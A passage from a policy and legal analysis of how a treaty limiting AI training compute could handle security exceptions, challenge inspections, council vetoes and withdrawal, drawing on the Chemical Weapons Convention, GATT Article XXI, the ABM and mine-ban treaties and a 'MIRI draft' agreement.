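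| "In time of war or other emergency in international relations, a Party may conduct a training run that it considers necessary for its essential security interests. It may do so only if it has first given the other Parties its reasons in writing." | Good faith, whether an emergency exists, whether the run falls within it, and whether the party gave reasons in advance | Whether the run is necessary |
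| "A Party may conduct a training run if it proves that the run is necessary to protect its essential security interests and that no smaller run would suffice." | All of the above except the emergency, and also the necessity and size of the run | Which security policy to pursue |

Under the open wording in the first row, review would achieve almost nothing. In trade, the good-faith test works because some claims are far-fetched, such as Sweden's past defence of import quotas on shoes as a matter of national security. But a large general-purpose model could plausibly help with code-breaking, logistics, weapons design or cyber defence, so a ministry could pass the test with a one-paragraph justification. A reviewer might still catch a government that released the model to paying customers a month later, but only after the model had been trained.

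An emergency condition is more useful because a party cannot satisfy it just by describing what the model is for. It would exclude runs in quiet times and commercial projects that a government relabels as defence. But an emergency can last for years. The panel in the Russia case found one that began in 2014 and was still going on at the end of 2016. Two countries racing to build more powerful AI might also create the tension that each then cites to justify its next run. Drafters could reduce this risk by limiting the exception to armed conflict, but that would make the clause less attractive to a government that fears falling behind before a war starts.

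The necessity test in the last row gives the reviewer the most power, but applying it requires information that a defence ministry will not want to hand over. The rule on proof therefore matters as much as the word "necessary". The United States had stopped taking part in the Nicaragua case by the time the ICJ ruled on the embargo, and the lack of evidence counted against it. Russia disclosed very little in 2019 but still won. If the party that wants to train has to prove its case, it will lose the exception by keeping its evidence secret.

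Drafters of a compute agreement should also be wary of copying paragraph (a) of Article XXI, which lets a member withhold any information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. The paragraph does not limit this right to listed circumstances. Russia relied on it in declining to explain its measures further. In a compute agreement, the same paragraph could let a party leave chips out of its declarations without claiming an exception for a training run. The other parties might then not know there was anything to dispute.

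The best argument for self-judging wording is that states have mostly used it sparingly. The WTO panel surveyed decades of practice and found that most uses of the emergency provision involved armed conflict or acute crisis, not disguised protectionism. It also observed that exceptions had helped GATT gain wide acceptance. Both points carry some weight for compute, since Washington and Beijing would probably refuse to let foreign judges decide which weapons research they need. But governments had a reason for restraint in trade, because their own exporters suffer when other countries copy an abuse. In a contest over AI, a government may expect the first large training run to give it a lasting lead. The effects would also be harder to reverse than a tariff, because the state would still know how to build the model.

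Even a strict clause would need a fast tribunal. Nicaragua applied to the International Court of Justice on 9 April 1984 and waited more than 26 months for judgment in *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*. Djibouti waited almost 29 months. The chronology in the court's *Certain Questions of Mutual Assistance in Criminal Matters* (2008) shows that seven of those passed before the court could enter the case on its list, because it needed France's consent. Ukraine waited nearly 31 months for the panel's report, and China waited 56 months in the steel dispute. In 31 months, a cluster of 10,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation could complete more than 300 runs of 10^24 FLOP.

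Courts can issue interim orders much faster. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) issued one on 10 May 1984, 31 days after Nicaragua filed its case (ICJ 1986). In 31 days, the same cluster would perform about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, more than ten times the limit. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take it nine and a half months, so an order after a month would still prevent nearly 90 per cent of the training. But the ICJ can act only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Neither the United States nor China accepts it in general, so the agreement would have to provide for ICJ jurisdiction or create its own tribunal.

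A ruling issued after the training run would still establish whether the other parties may lawfully respond, but it could not undo the training. To get a ruling in time, drafters would have to require the party to give notice before the run and wait for the reviewer's decision before starting. The clause would then be close to an authorised exemption, and a government that insisted on the words "it considers" would have little reason to accept the wait.

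## Refusing inspection and vetoing findings

A government can accept a training limit in full, claim no exception to it and still prevent anyone from checking whether it complies. It can turn inspectors away, or use its vote on the agreement's council to block the inspection. Unlike a government that invokes a security exception, it does not have to admit that there is something to excuse. It can keep insisting that the site complies with the limit, and this may be true.

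The most useful precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997, has 193 parties, and bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Its inspectors face some of the difficulties that inspectors of AI chips would face. Private companies own most of the plants, make lawful products in them and have trade secrets to protect. Some equipment can make either a pesticide or a nerve agent.

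### Challenge inspections under the Convention

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, routinely inspects plants that governments have declared. For other suspicions, Article IX lets any party request a challenge inspection of any place on another party's territory or under its control, and the other party has to allow it. Article IX and the Convention's verification annex set out the procedure:

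- The requesting state names the site and explains its concern to the OPCW's Director-General and its Executive Council, which has 41 members.
- The council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It needs three quarters of all its members, or 31 votes, to find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the Convention's scope. Neither the requesting state nor the suspected state takes part in the decision.
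- The inspectors fly in, and the host must let them inside the site's perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.
- They have up to 84 hours on site, unless the host agrees to more, and then report what they found.

If the council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead. To stop it, a suspected government would have to persuade 31 others within 12 hours that the request was an abuse.

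A formal finding is harder to obtain than an inspection, because the council decides matters of substance by two thirds of all its members. An accuser therefore needs 28 votes, and a state with enough support on the council can avoid a finding. Even a great power cannot block a finding alone. In April 2021, the Convention's parties voted by 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights over its use of chemical weapons, even though Russia and China voted against it.

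### Managed access

The Convention lets a host government limit an inspection to protect its secrets, but not cancel one for that reason. Under managed access, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and displays, log off computers, and limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present. It may also ask the inspectors to pick a number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them or, in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site. A host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the compliance concern in some other way. The annex also allows measures necessary to protect national security, as long as the host does not use them to conceal a violation.

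Much of this would need rewriting for a compute agreement. Inspectors at a chemical plant lose little if the office computers are off, because the evidence is in the vessels, pipes and residue. At a data centre, they come to examine the computers themselves, and they would learn little if the host could shroud its electronics and log off every machine. A workable list would have to start from what inspectors can learn without reading the data, such as the number of chips in a randomly chosen hall, the power those chips draw and the traffic between them.

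In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues propose something like this for declared facilities. Sites that matter for national security could have more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security rules for those who do enter. They expect some militaries and intelligence agencies to want no monitoring at all, but argue that someone would still have to verify that these data centres are not being used for dangerous AI work. They concede that unequal treatment could hurt the agreement if other parties think it unfair. The draft does not specify how sensitive a site must be to qualify, so a government could ask for light inspection nearly everywhere.

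Delay is also a bigger problem for compute than for chemicals, because chemical residues can survive a hurried clean-up, whereas an operator can delete training logs in minutes. In the 108 hours that the Convention allows, a site with 10,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation could perform about 1.6 × 10^24 operations, more than enough for a forbidden training run. The MIRI draft shortens the delay to 24 hours, during which the site may be under surveillance and officials from another party may search people and vehicles that leave it. These measures would not stop anyone from wiping a disk or sending a model out over the network, but they would make it very hard to truck away a thousand chips. Under the draft, an undeclared cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents is a breach whatever it has been computing, so a prompt inspection could prove a breach even if every log were gone.

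### The American waiver

Congress added a national waiver to protect American secrets, rather than relying on managed access alone. Section 307 of the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* (U.S. Congress, 1998) lets the President refuse a request to inspect any American facility if he concludes that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security.

The President's power to refuse inspections under Section 307 covers both private and government plants, and both routine and challenge inspections. He only has to decide that an inspection poses a possible threat, and he does not have to give the OPCW a reason. The section's opening words, "Consistent with the objective of eliminating chemical weapons", suggest that he may not use the power to hide a weapons programme, but an outsider could hardly check whether he was doing so without the inspection.

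Congress requires an annual report on inspections, which must state how many inspectors the United States has barred and describe cases in which inspections in other countries were disrupted or delayed. The Act's list of what the report must contain does not mention inspections that the President has refused at home.

Refusing a challenge inspection under Section 307 would still breach Article IX, because a state cannot justify breaking a treaty by pointing to its own legislation. The waiver has effect only in American law. The Act makes it unlawful for anyone, including a company, to wilfully refuse entry to an authorised inspection, but it gives the president the power to refuse one.

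Other parts of the Act allow an inspection but make it less informative. The Act forbids sending samples collected in the United States to laboratories abroad, a condition the Senate had already set for ratification in 1997. The Convention lets inspectors send samples to OPCW-designated laboratories for off-site analysis, and some of these are American, so analysis is still possible. But if an American laboratory reports that a sample is clean, the state that requested the inspection has to trust a laboratory in the country it suspects.

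The MIRI draft similarly bars inspectors from taking storage devices or data out of a facility where a monitored training run takes place. It partly makes up for this by requiring the host to give the technical body copies of the model on request, including the finished one, so some evidence leaves the host's control.

The government must also ask the owner for consent, which the owner may withhold "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses, inspectors need a warrant. For a routine inspection, a judge must promptly issue an administrative warrant if the government shows that the site is subject to inspection and that the OPCW selected it properly. A challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. A foreign government that suspected an American plant of a violation would therefore need evidence that would satisfy an American judge, and it might prefer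 to keep that evidence secret.

The Act also exempts companies from reports and routine inspections on substances with less than 10 per cent of a chemical on the Convention's Schedule 2 list or less than 80 per cent of one on its Schedule 3 list. The Convention had left the parties to agree on what counts as a low concentration, but Congress chose its own figures. A compute agreement that said only that "large" clusters must be declared would make it easy for parties to choose their own thresholds too. The MIRI draft avoids this by putting the figure in the text.

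### What the Senate claimed for itself

Article XXII forbids reservations to the Convention's articles. The U.S. Senate (1997) required the President to inform all other parties that the Senate reserved the right to attach reservations anyway. It added that American negotiators should not agree to such bans in future treaties. Another condition states that nothing in the Convention requires action that the Constitution prohibits, "as interpreted by the United States". A ban on reservations in a compute agreement would therefore face an objection the Senate has already recorded. The ban also would not cover a waiver that Congress later passed as ordinary legislation.

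The Senate did value challenge inspections of other countries. If the President finds persuasive information that a party is violating the Convention in a way that threatens American security, he must urgently seek a challenge inspection to show the world the violation. The following year, Congress gave him the power to refuse such inspections in the United States.

Defenders of these provisions mainly wanted to protect secrets and constitutional rights. Foreign inspectors at a weapons laboratory or a defence contractor might be spies, and a sample might reveal more than whether nerve agent is present. To address these risks, the Act requires an FBI agent to accompany every inspection team. It also imposes at least ten years of sanctions on an inspector who leaks an American company's secrets, if the leak makes the United States liable for damages. The defenders also worried that inspections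 might violate the Fourth Amendment, which protects people and businesses from unreasonable searches.

The Fourth Amendment is a good reason for the warrant rules, and the Convention's annex already directs hosts to take account of their constitutional obligations on searches. But the amendment doesn't justify section 307, because the President can refuse an inspection even if the owner has consented or a judge has issued a warrant. Secrecy is a stronger argument, but managed access is meant to protect secrets during inspections. One could still argue that even a restricted visit would reveal too much at a few sites, and that a government needs a last resort for them. The assurances may also have been needed for ratification. The Senate approved the Convention by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed.

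### What happened afterwards

Critics predicted that other states would copy the American provisions, until the Convention's inspections were worth little anywhere. Showing that a state had copied them would take evidence such as a parliamentary debate in which legislators cited the American law. A similar clause alone would not be enough, since any government with military secrets has its own reasons for wanting one.

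No party requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years, so no U.S. president had the chance to refuse one. Reasons other than the waiver could explain this. The requesting state may have to reveal intelligence, which U.S. law restricts. The Senate barred officials from giving intelligence to the OPCW without elaborate safeguards, and it excused the President from seeking a challenge inspection if doing so would endanger sources or methods. Also, if the inspectors find nothing, they clear a state that may be guilty, and the accused state can retaliate with a request of its own.

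The lack of requests does not show that the waiver is harmless either. Nobody has tested it in the situation it was written for, where one great power has good evidence against another and the suspected site is military. A compute agreement would probably reach that situation sooner, because both leading parties would be under suspicion from the start.

An agreement on AI compute would need American implementing legislation, and Congress could copy section 307 of the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act almost word for word. The problem of inspectors needing warrants looks easier to solve. Scher and colleagues note that the United States keeps two resident federal inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and that meat producers may not slaughter animals unless federal inspectors are present. Data-centre operators could similarly accept inspection as a condition of a licence.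 For chemicals, however, Congress limited this approach by providing that nobody may be required to waive a constitutional right as a condition of a federal contract or benefit. If a law on AI chips contained the same provision, companies that run data centres for the Pentagon could insist on a warrant for every challenge inspection.

### A council of two

A state that refuses a challenge inspection under the Convention breaks the treaty. The MIRI draft would let the two most important parties block one without breaking anything. Its Executive Council begins with the United States and China as the only members, and "all proactive Executive Council decisions require consensus". Suppose that Washington suspects an undeclared cluster in China. The draft's procedure would go like this:

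1. Washington notifies Beijing, the council and the head of the technical body. Beijing has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to provide clarification. The Convention allows ten days for a reply.
2. If the answer does not settle the matter, Washington asks the council for help and may request a challenge inspection.
3. The council considers the evidence and decides. Both members must agree, so Beijing can end the request by saying no.
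4. If Beijing agrees, it must grant access within 24 hours. Both governments must have approved the inspectors, whom the technical body draws from lists prepared in advance. A country need not accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the council raises the limit, again by consensus.
5. The inspectors report to the council, which determines whether China has violated the agreement. If it finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, order China to give up chips or call for sanctions.

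The article on disputes has no voting rule of its own, so the general rule presumably applies to the last step too. The draft does not define "proactive", so Washington could argue that a finding of fact is not a proactive decision, but an order to surrender chips surely is one. Beijing could therefore admit the inspectors, let them find the cluster and still veto the consequences, as could Washington if the roles were reversed.

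Scher and colleagues say that they modelled their challenge inspections on the Convention's. Under the Convention, a requested inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it. Their draft keeps the right to request an inspection but requires the council to vote for it first.

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, falls between the two. It appears on the If Anyone Builds It site, which accompanies a 2025 book that argues for a halt to the development of superintelligence. The council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members elected by the parties. Each member has one vote, and a majority can approve a challenge inspection. The suspected state may vote on its own case but has no veto.

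The difference is easiest to see from the position of a suspected great power that wants to keep inspectors out:

| Text | Rule for a challenge inspection | Support the suspected power needs to block it |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Goes ahead unless 31 of 41 council members vote against it | 31 other governments |
| Earlier draft | Goes ahead if 8 of 15 council members vote for it | 7 other governments, if it sits on the council |
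| MIRI draft | Goes ahead if both council members agree | None |

The veto in the MIRI draft could also protect other countries. A state outside the council cannot block an inspection of its own territory, but the United States could block one for an ally that hosts American data centres, and China could do the same for a partner. The draft allows the council to grow. If new members join under the same rule, each will have a veto, so a more representative council would be even easier to block.

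### Vetoes that favour restraint

Whether requiring consensus helps the state that wants to do more depends on what happens when the members disagree. The MIRI draft is inconsistent about this.

| Decision | Result if the United States and China disagree |
|---|---|
| Challenge inspection | No inspection |
| Finding of a violation | No finding, and no sanctions or other measures by the council |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The run cannot start |
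| Transfer of chipmaking equipment between parties | No transfer |
| Emergency tightening of a training threshold | The old threshold returns after 30 days at the latest |
| Amendment of the agreement | The text stays as it is |

A monitored training run needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and either side may withhold it or demand changes. This veto prevents computing rather than hiding it. The rule applies to runs in every country and the draft does not limit the grounds for refusal, so China could stop a French company from training a medical model. Each power could also hold up the other's harmless projects to gain leverage in an unrelated dispute. Governments harmed by this would have a fair argument for an exemption.

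The earlier draft was more lenient on this point. The treaty's own agency would review each training run, and a run would count as approved if the agency did not respond within 30 days. The agency could extend the deadline by giving notice, and parties could appeal against excessive delays. The later version makes it easier to block both monitored training runs and inspections.

Each council member can veto the technical body's decisions, which further weakens the rules on declared sites. If the technical body cannot verify what a group of chips is doing, the operator must power them off, and the body can also order a pause in a monitored run that shows worrying results. Read literally, the veto would let either power cancel a shutdown order for its own data centre. The drafters may not have intended that, and one added sentence could rule it out.

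### What a blocked inspection leaves

If either the United States or China vetoed an inspection under the MIRI draft, the other would still have its own evidence and would know that the inspection had been refused. The draft provides for separate American and Chinese verification efforts, built on each country's intelligence services, and requires the technical body to give both efforts everything it receives, unfiltered. Parties may not interfere with each other's satellites and other remote monitoring, or deliberately conceal things from them, and they must offer asylum to whistleblowers. Continuous monitoring of declared facilities goes on whether or not the council approves a challenge inspection. A party may also take protective action on credible evidence without waiting for the council.

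However, national intelligence is weakest in the cases that matter most. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments may be unable to see what a rival does inside its military facilities. Satellites may also miss a site large enough for a forbidden training run. Similarly, in 1997 the Senate noted that the US intelligence community had a "low level of confidence" in its ability to monitor compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention.

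Secret evidence also persuades fewer people. A government that cannot reveal its sources has to ask others to trust it, and the accused will say that the government invented the story. A report from inspectors whom the accused approved is much harder to dismiss.

The other parties would be worst off, because they could request an inspection but not vote on it, and only the United States and China would have a right to everything the technical body knows. Most countries lack the satellites or intelligence agents to make up for this. Under the If Anyone Builds It text, the agency would keep information about declared training runs confidential unless it determined that a run violated the treaty. It would then have to give every party enough information to judge for itself.

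### Why the drafters gave both powers a veto

Scher and colleagues defend the council on practical grounds. They argue that no agreement is viable unless both the United States and China join, and that the rules have to reflect each country's power over AI. They want to give each side the assurance it needs while restricting its autonomy as little as possible. A small council can also act quickly, and a consensus rule for amendments makes it harder for political pressure to weaken the limits.

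These are good reasons to give both countries a permanent seat and a veto over changes to the text, but weaker reasons to let each block inspections of itself. Both countries joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives neither that power. Chemical weapons were an easier case, though, because the United States had already decided to destroy its stockpile, whereas both governments regard AI as central to their future strength.

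The American waiver can support either side of this argument. On one reading, a great power that does not get a veto in the treaty will write one into its own law, so the drafters may as well include it openly. But if a president used section 307 to refuse a challenge inspection, the United States would be in breach, and the other parties could say so and respond. Under the MIRI draft, the United States would be using a right that all the parties had accepted, and the others would have neither evidence from the site nor a breach to object to.

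## Withdrawal to protect "supreme interests"

A party can withdraw from an agreement instead of arguing about exceptions or turning inspectors away. Withdrawal is the most open unilateral exemption, because the party announces it in advance, and the most complete, because it ends every obligation. Many arms control treaties use nearly the same wording, which allows a party to withdraw if it "decides that extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have "jeopardized the supreme interests" of its country. The party gives notice, and the withdrawal takes effect when the notice period ends.

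The word "decides" makes the clause self-judging, as "it considers" does in Article XXI of GATT. Outsiders could more easily dispute whether the events relate to the treaty's subject, but if that subject is AI, almost any strategic setback would relate to it. Some treaties also require an explanation. A state leaving the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, must explain its reasons to the UN Security Council. The MIRI draft requires only notice to its technical body, so a government could leave without giving a reason.

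*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) surveys how earlier agreements on weapons and the environment handle withdrawal. The table combines some of its findings with precedents that Scher and colleagues cite for the MIRI draft.

| Agreement | Notice | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | Extraordinary events |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | Extraordinary events, with a statement to the Security Council |
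| START (1991) | 6 months | Extraordinary events |
| Anti-personnel mine ban (1997) | 6 months | Full explanation; no exit takes effect during an armed conflict |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | 12 months | Extraordinary events; no exit takes effect during an armed conflict |
| Paris Agreement on climate | 1 year | No notice in the first three years |
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years | A minimum term of about 14 years; one party's notice ended the treaty for all |

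A state gives up more by withdrawing from an agreement than by claiming an exception to it. Under Article 44 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a party can withdraw only from the whole treaty, unless the treaty or the other parties allow partial withdrawal. A government that withdrew only because it objected to inspectors on its bases would therefore also lose its legal right to hold the other parties to their limits.

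### If the agreement has no exit clause

The Vienna Convention sets default rules for treaties that do not mention withdrawal. Article 54 lets a party leave at any time if all the others consent. Without their consent, Article 56 allows withdrawal only if the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A party withdrawing under Article 56 must give at least twelve months' notice. The argument for an implied right would be weak in a compute agreement, because exit clauses are so common in arms control that leaving one out would look deliberate.

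Article 62 offers another way out, for a fundamental change of circumstances. A party can rely on it only if:

- the parties did not foresee the change;
- the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent;
- the change radically transforms the extent of the obligations still to be performed;
- the change did not result from the invoking party's own breach.

A party that meets these conditions may withdraw from the treaty or suspend it. It must notify the others and give its reasons, then wait at least three months unless the matter is especially urgent. If another party objects, the two must seek a peaceful settlement, and after twelve months either can start conciliation.

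Finke suggests that Article 62 might apply to a compute agreement if a state outside it gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. But this would be hard to call unforeseen, since Scher and colleagues already name outside countries as one of the main threats to their agreement. It is also doubtful that the third condition would be met. Obeying a limit of 10^24 FLOP would harm members much more if an outsider were training larger models, but the obligation itself would not change.

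### North Korea and the United States

North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993 and reversed its decision before the notice period ended. The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice at any time before it takes effect. A government can therefore give notice, see what the other parties offer, and then stay.

In 2003, North Korea withdrew again, citing hostile American policy and an International Atomic Energy Agency resolution. According to Finke, the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, and the United States still considers North Korea to be violating the treaty. North Korea nonetheless tested a nuclear device in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions, but Scher and colleagues concede that these were not enough to end the weapons programme.

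The United States used the same kind of clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union that restricted defences against long-range missiles. In December 2001, President George W. Bush said that the treaty "hinders our government's ability to develop ways to protect our people" from future attacks by terrorists or rogue states. He also said that the world had changed a great deal since the Soviet collapse. Russia called the decision a mistake, but the clause gave it no way to block the withdrawal. Because the treaty was bilateral, it ended when the withdrawal took effect in 2002.

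The ABM Treaty was meant to hinder missile defence. Bush argued, in effect, that the United States now wanted something it had agreed to give up, and that other countries had made this more urgent. A president could give almost the same reason for leaving a compute agreement, by arguing that the limit keeps the country from building the AI it needs to counter a hostile state's AI. The standard withdrawal clause would not rule out that reason.

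### The mine ban, 2025–2026

The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, often called the Ottawa Convention, had no withdrawals for 25 years. Then Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left in 2025 and 2026, citing the threat from neighbouring Russia, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel*. Russia never joined the treaty. Humanitarian organisations condemned the withdrawals, and many parties asked the five countries to reconsider. But none of them was at war, and few critics disputed that the treaty allowed them to leave.

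Poland's exit took effect on 20 February 2026, six months after it began the process. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said that the country could now mine its eastern border within 48 hours if a threat arose, according to a Reuters report cited in Mail.ru's *СМИ*. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines from domestic manufacturers and that Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028. Most of these mines did not exist when the notice periods ended, so neighbouring countries still had time to react after the legal restraint ended. But a party to a compute agreement that already had AI chips installed could start a forbidden training run on the day its withdrawal took effect.

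Ukraine was in a different position because it was at war. The treaty normally lets a party leave six months after giving notice. JURIST's *Ukraine condemned for withdrawing from mine ban treaty* (2025) quotes the exception, under which a party that is in an armed conflict when the six months end remains bound until the conflict is over. Ukraine therefore claimed to suspend the treaty instead, although the text does not provide for suspension. Its notice, reproduced in the United Nations' *C.N.385.2025.TREATIES-XXVI.5 (Depositary Notification)* (2025), is a single sentence that refers to the Vienna Convention in general and gives no reasons. Ukraine submitted it on 18 July 2025 and dated the suspension from 17 July, so it did not observe the three-month wait and could at best have pleaded special urgency.

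Ukraine's foreign ministry, quoted in Ukrinform's *MFA explains Ukraine's decision to withdraw from Ottawa Convention*, said that Russia's mass use of mines had given it an "asymmetric advantage". The draft law relied on Article 62, on the grounds that Ukraine had joined the mine ban trusting in the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it, and that the invasion had destroyed that assurance.

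Human Rights Watch's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) rejects this argument. The treaty prohibits mines "under any circumstances" and does not permit reservations. Ukraine may not have expected a war on this scale, but it could have foreseen some war, and it accepted a treaty written for wartime. The paper adds that Article 62 of the Vienna Convention does not cover the outbreak of hostilities, because Article 73 leaves the effects of war on treaties outside the Convention's rules.

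In *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (Lieber Institute, 2025), two lawyers at Ukraine's defence ministry, writing in a personal capacity, concede that an ordinary war would hardly be enough to justify suspension. They argue that the failure of Ukraine's security guarantees and an alleged attempt to exterminate its people are much more serious changes. They also ask who could rule on the matter, since the meeting of the treaty's parties has no power to judge violations.

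That meeting took place in December 2025. Its final report, quoted in NPA's *States Parties Affirm*, concluded that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation and consequently its obligations". Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia were among the countries that objected formally. The other parties had denied Ukraine a legal excuse, but they could not make it comply. In November 2026 the Landmine Monitor, a yearly report by a campaign group's research arm, found that Ukraine was using and producing anti-personnel mines, some of them 3D-printed and dropped from drones.

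The ban on leaving in wartime did not keep Ukraine's mines out of use, and it may have led its neighbours to leave sooner. A government that fears an invasion has good reason to leave while it still can. Polish defence minister Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz came close to saying this when he explained that Poland had left so as not to miss its chance to defend itself. If a compute agreement blocked withdrawal during a war, a government that expected one would have the same reason to leave early. But danger does not drive every state away from a treaty. Lebanon joined the mine ban on 1 May 2026 during an armed conflict, as Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) reports, and the treaty still has 162 parties.

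### Twelve months or four

Article XV of the MIRI draft copies the standard clause and adds conditions. The agreement has unlimited duration, and a party must give 12 months' notice before withdrawing. During that time, it must work with the technical body and the council to certify that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. It must either move its covered chip clusters (those above 16 H100-equivalents) and its chipmaking equipment out of its territory to a place under council-approved control, or make them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go beyond any precedent they could readily find.

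Finke proposes a shorter commitment with an easier exit. His agreement would last five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing the limits. The parties could then accept those conditions, extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Any party could leave earlier on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it, and Finke does not require a departing party to give up its chips.

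Finke bases his notice period on how quickly a data centre can be built. He imagines that a state outside the agreement, previously far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The members should be able to leave early enough to stay ahead. According to Epoch AI figures he cites, the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale frontier data centre is 12 months, but one frontier facility was finished in about four. Finke chose the shorter time for the notice period.

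Finke's reasoning depends on a limit much higher than the one in the MIRI draft. He assumes that a training run at the limit would take roughly as much compute as one American data centre contributes to a current frontier model. A thousand H100s can reach the MIRI draft's limit within a month, and an outsider could install them in an existing building. He accepts that construction could be faster at a smaller scale, and that a regime able to predict or prevent outside construction would undermine his calculation. His scenario also requires early detection. If the members needed two months to notice the building work, a four-month notice period would end two months after the data centre opened.

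Finke compares his proposed four-month notice period with those in 86 international agreements that the political scientists Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau studied in 2010. Four months is at the 28th percentile, which is short but not exceptional. The comparison only modestly supports his proposal, because a party to an ordinary agreement cannot do irreversible harm within hours of leaving.

Finke's proposal protects the party that leaves, which an outsider might overtake, while the proposal by Scher and colleagues protects the parties that stay, who want to be sure that the departing state cannot build a dangerous system.

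This also explains why Finke would leave the clause out if no outside state had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. To support omitting it, he cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the controversy over withdrawals from the Non-Proliferation and Anti-Ballistic Missile treaties. But the naval treaty let a party give notice once the minimum term was over, as Japan eventually did, so it is a better argument for a fixed term than for allowing no exit.

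Parties also leave because they distrust each other. The United States withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 over alleged Russian violations. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, after accusing the United States of non-compliance. Suspicion of each other would probably be the most common reason for the United States or China to want to leave, and it would exist even if every capable country had joined. If a party could prove a serious breach, the Vienna Convention would let it respond without an exit clause. But a party whose suspicions rested on a refused inspection would have no proof. Without a lawful exit, it might break the limit in secret, and the others would not get even four months' warning.

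### What a notice period achieves

Suppose the departing state has 100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent utilisation. They would perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, which comes to roughly 4 × 10^26 FLOP in four months and about 1.3 × 10^27 in twelve.

| | 4 months' notice | 12 months' notice |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute the state could use before exit if it ignored the limit | 4 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP |
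| The same, as a multiple of the 10^24 limit | About 400 | About 1,300 |
| Time from notice to completing a run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP if the limit holds until exit | 8 months | 16 months |

If the limit and the monitoring stay in force during the notice period, a longer period gives the other parties more time to try to resolve the complaint behind the withdrawal, prepare sanctions or make their own plans. If monitoring stops when the state gives notice, a longer period is worse, because the state can train in secret throughout it while the others still consider themselves bound. Twelve months' notice would give the state three times as long to do this as four months' notice.

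Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, withdrawal releases a state from its obligations only from the date it takes effect, so until then the state must obey the limit and admit inspectors. A drafter should still repeat this in the withdrawal clause, since a withdrawing government will look for ambiguity. The five European states apparently had no difficulty waiting six months before acquiring mines, but they were not in a race in which each month of delay mattered.

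Even a closely monitored state can use the notice period to prepare. Finke makes this point about agreements with a fixed end date, where developers who expect the limits to lapse could spend the last months preparing for larger projects. A departing state could likewise collect training data, hire staff and connect power supplies without starting a forbidden training run, then exceed the old limit within hours of leaving.

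### Would a departing state give up its chips?

The disarmament rule in the MIRI draft is meant to address this, since a state that gives up its chips before leaving gains little from being free of the limit. But a government that leaves because it fears falling behind in AI wants its chips for the same reason. Under the draft, it would have to invoke its supreme interests and then give up the equipment it considers necessary to protect them. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, 100,000 H100s would be worth about $3 billion, and the strategic loss would probably matter much more.

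A small country that found the inspections too expensive might agree to move or disable its chips, particularly if someone paid for the hardware. The United States or China almost certainly would not. Either could also use its place on the council, where decisions require consensus, to reject every proposed destination for its chips. It would then still have to disable them. But withdrawal under the draft does not depend on certification, so a state that had disabled nothing could argue after twelve months that it had withdrawn.

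The other parties could answer that the duty arose before the exit and survives it. The Vienna Convention partly supports them, because withdrawal does not cancel obligations created through the treaty's execution before the withdrawal took effect. General international law would help them less. Article 43 preserves duties that a state has under that law, but according to a commentary reposted in Practice Source's *Ukraine Symposium*, it is doubtful that even the mine ban has become such a duty for states like Finland and Lithuania, because many militarily important countries never accepted it. A limit on training compute would be too new to be backed by any customary rule.

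As a last resort, a state that has left remains subject to Protective Actions under the draft if there is credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence. These range from sabotage by cyberattack to military strikes on AI hardware. Scher and colleagues cite the 2006 sanctions on North Korea as a precedent for acting against a former party. Those sanctions came from the Security Council, where both the United States and China have a veto, so the precedent applies only to smaller states. Military strikes on data centres in a nuclear-armed country would carry a risk of war that the other parties might consider worse than the withdrawal.

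Scher and colleagues share some of these doubts. They describe barriers to withdrawal as challenging in practice and cite North Korea as a state that accepted the consequences and carried on. They mention two stronger options, putting shutdown devices inside the chips and locating data centres in third countries, but leave both out of the draft.

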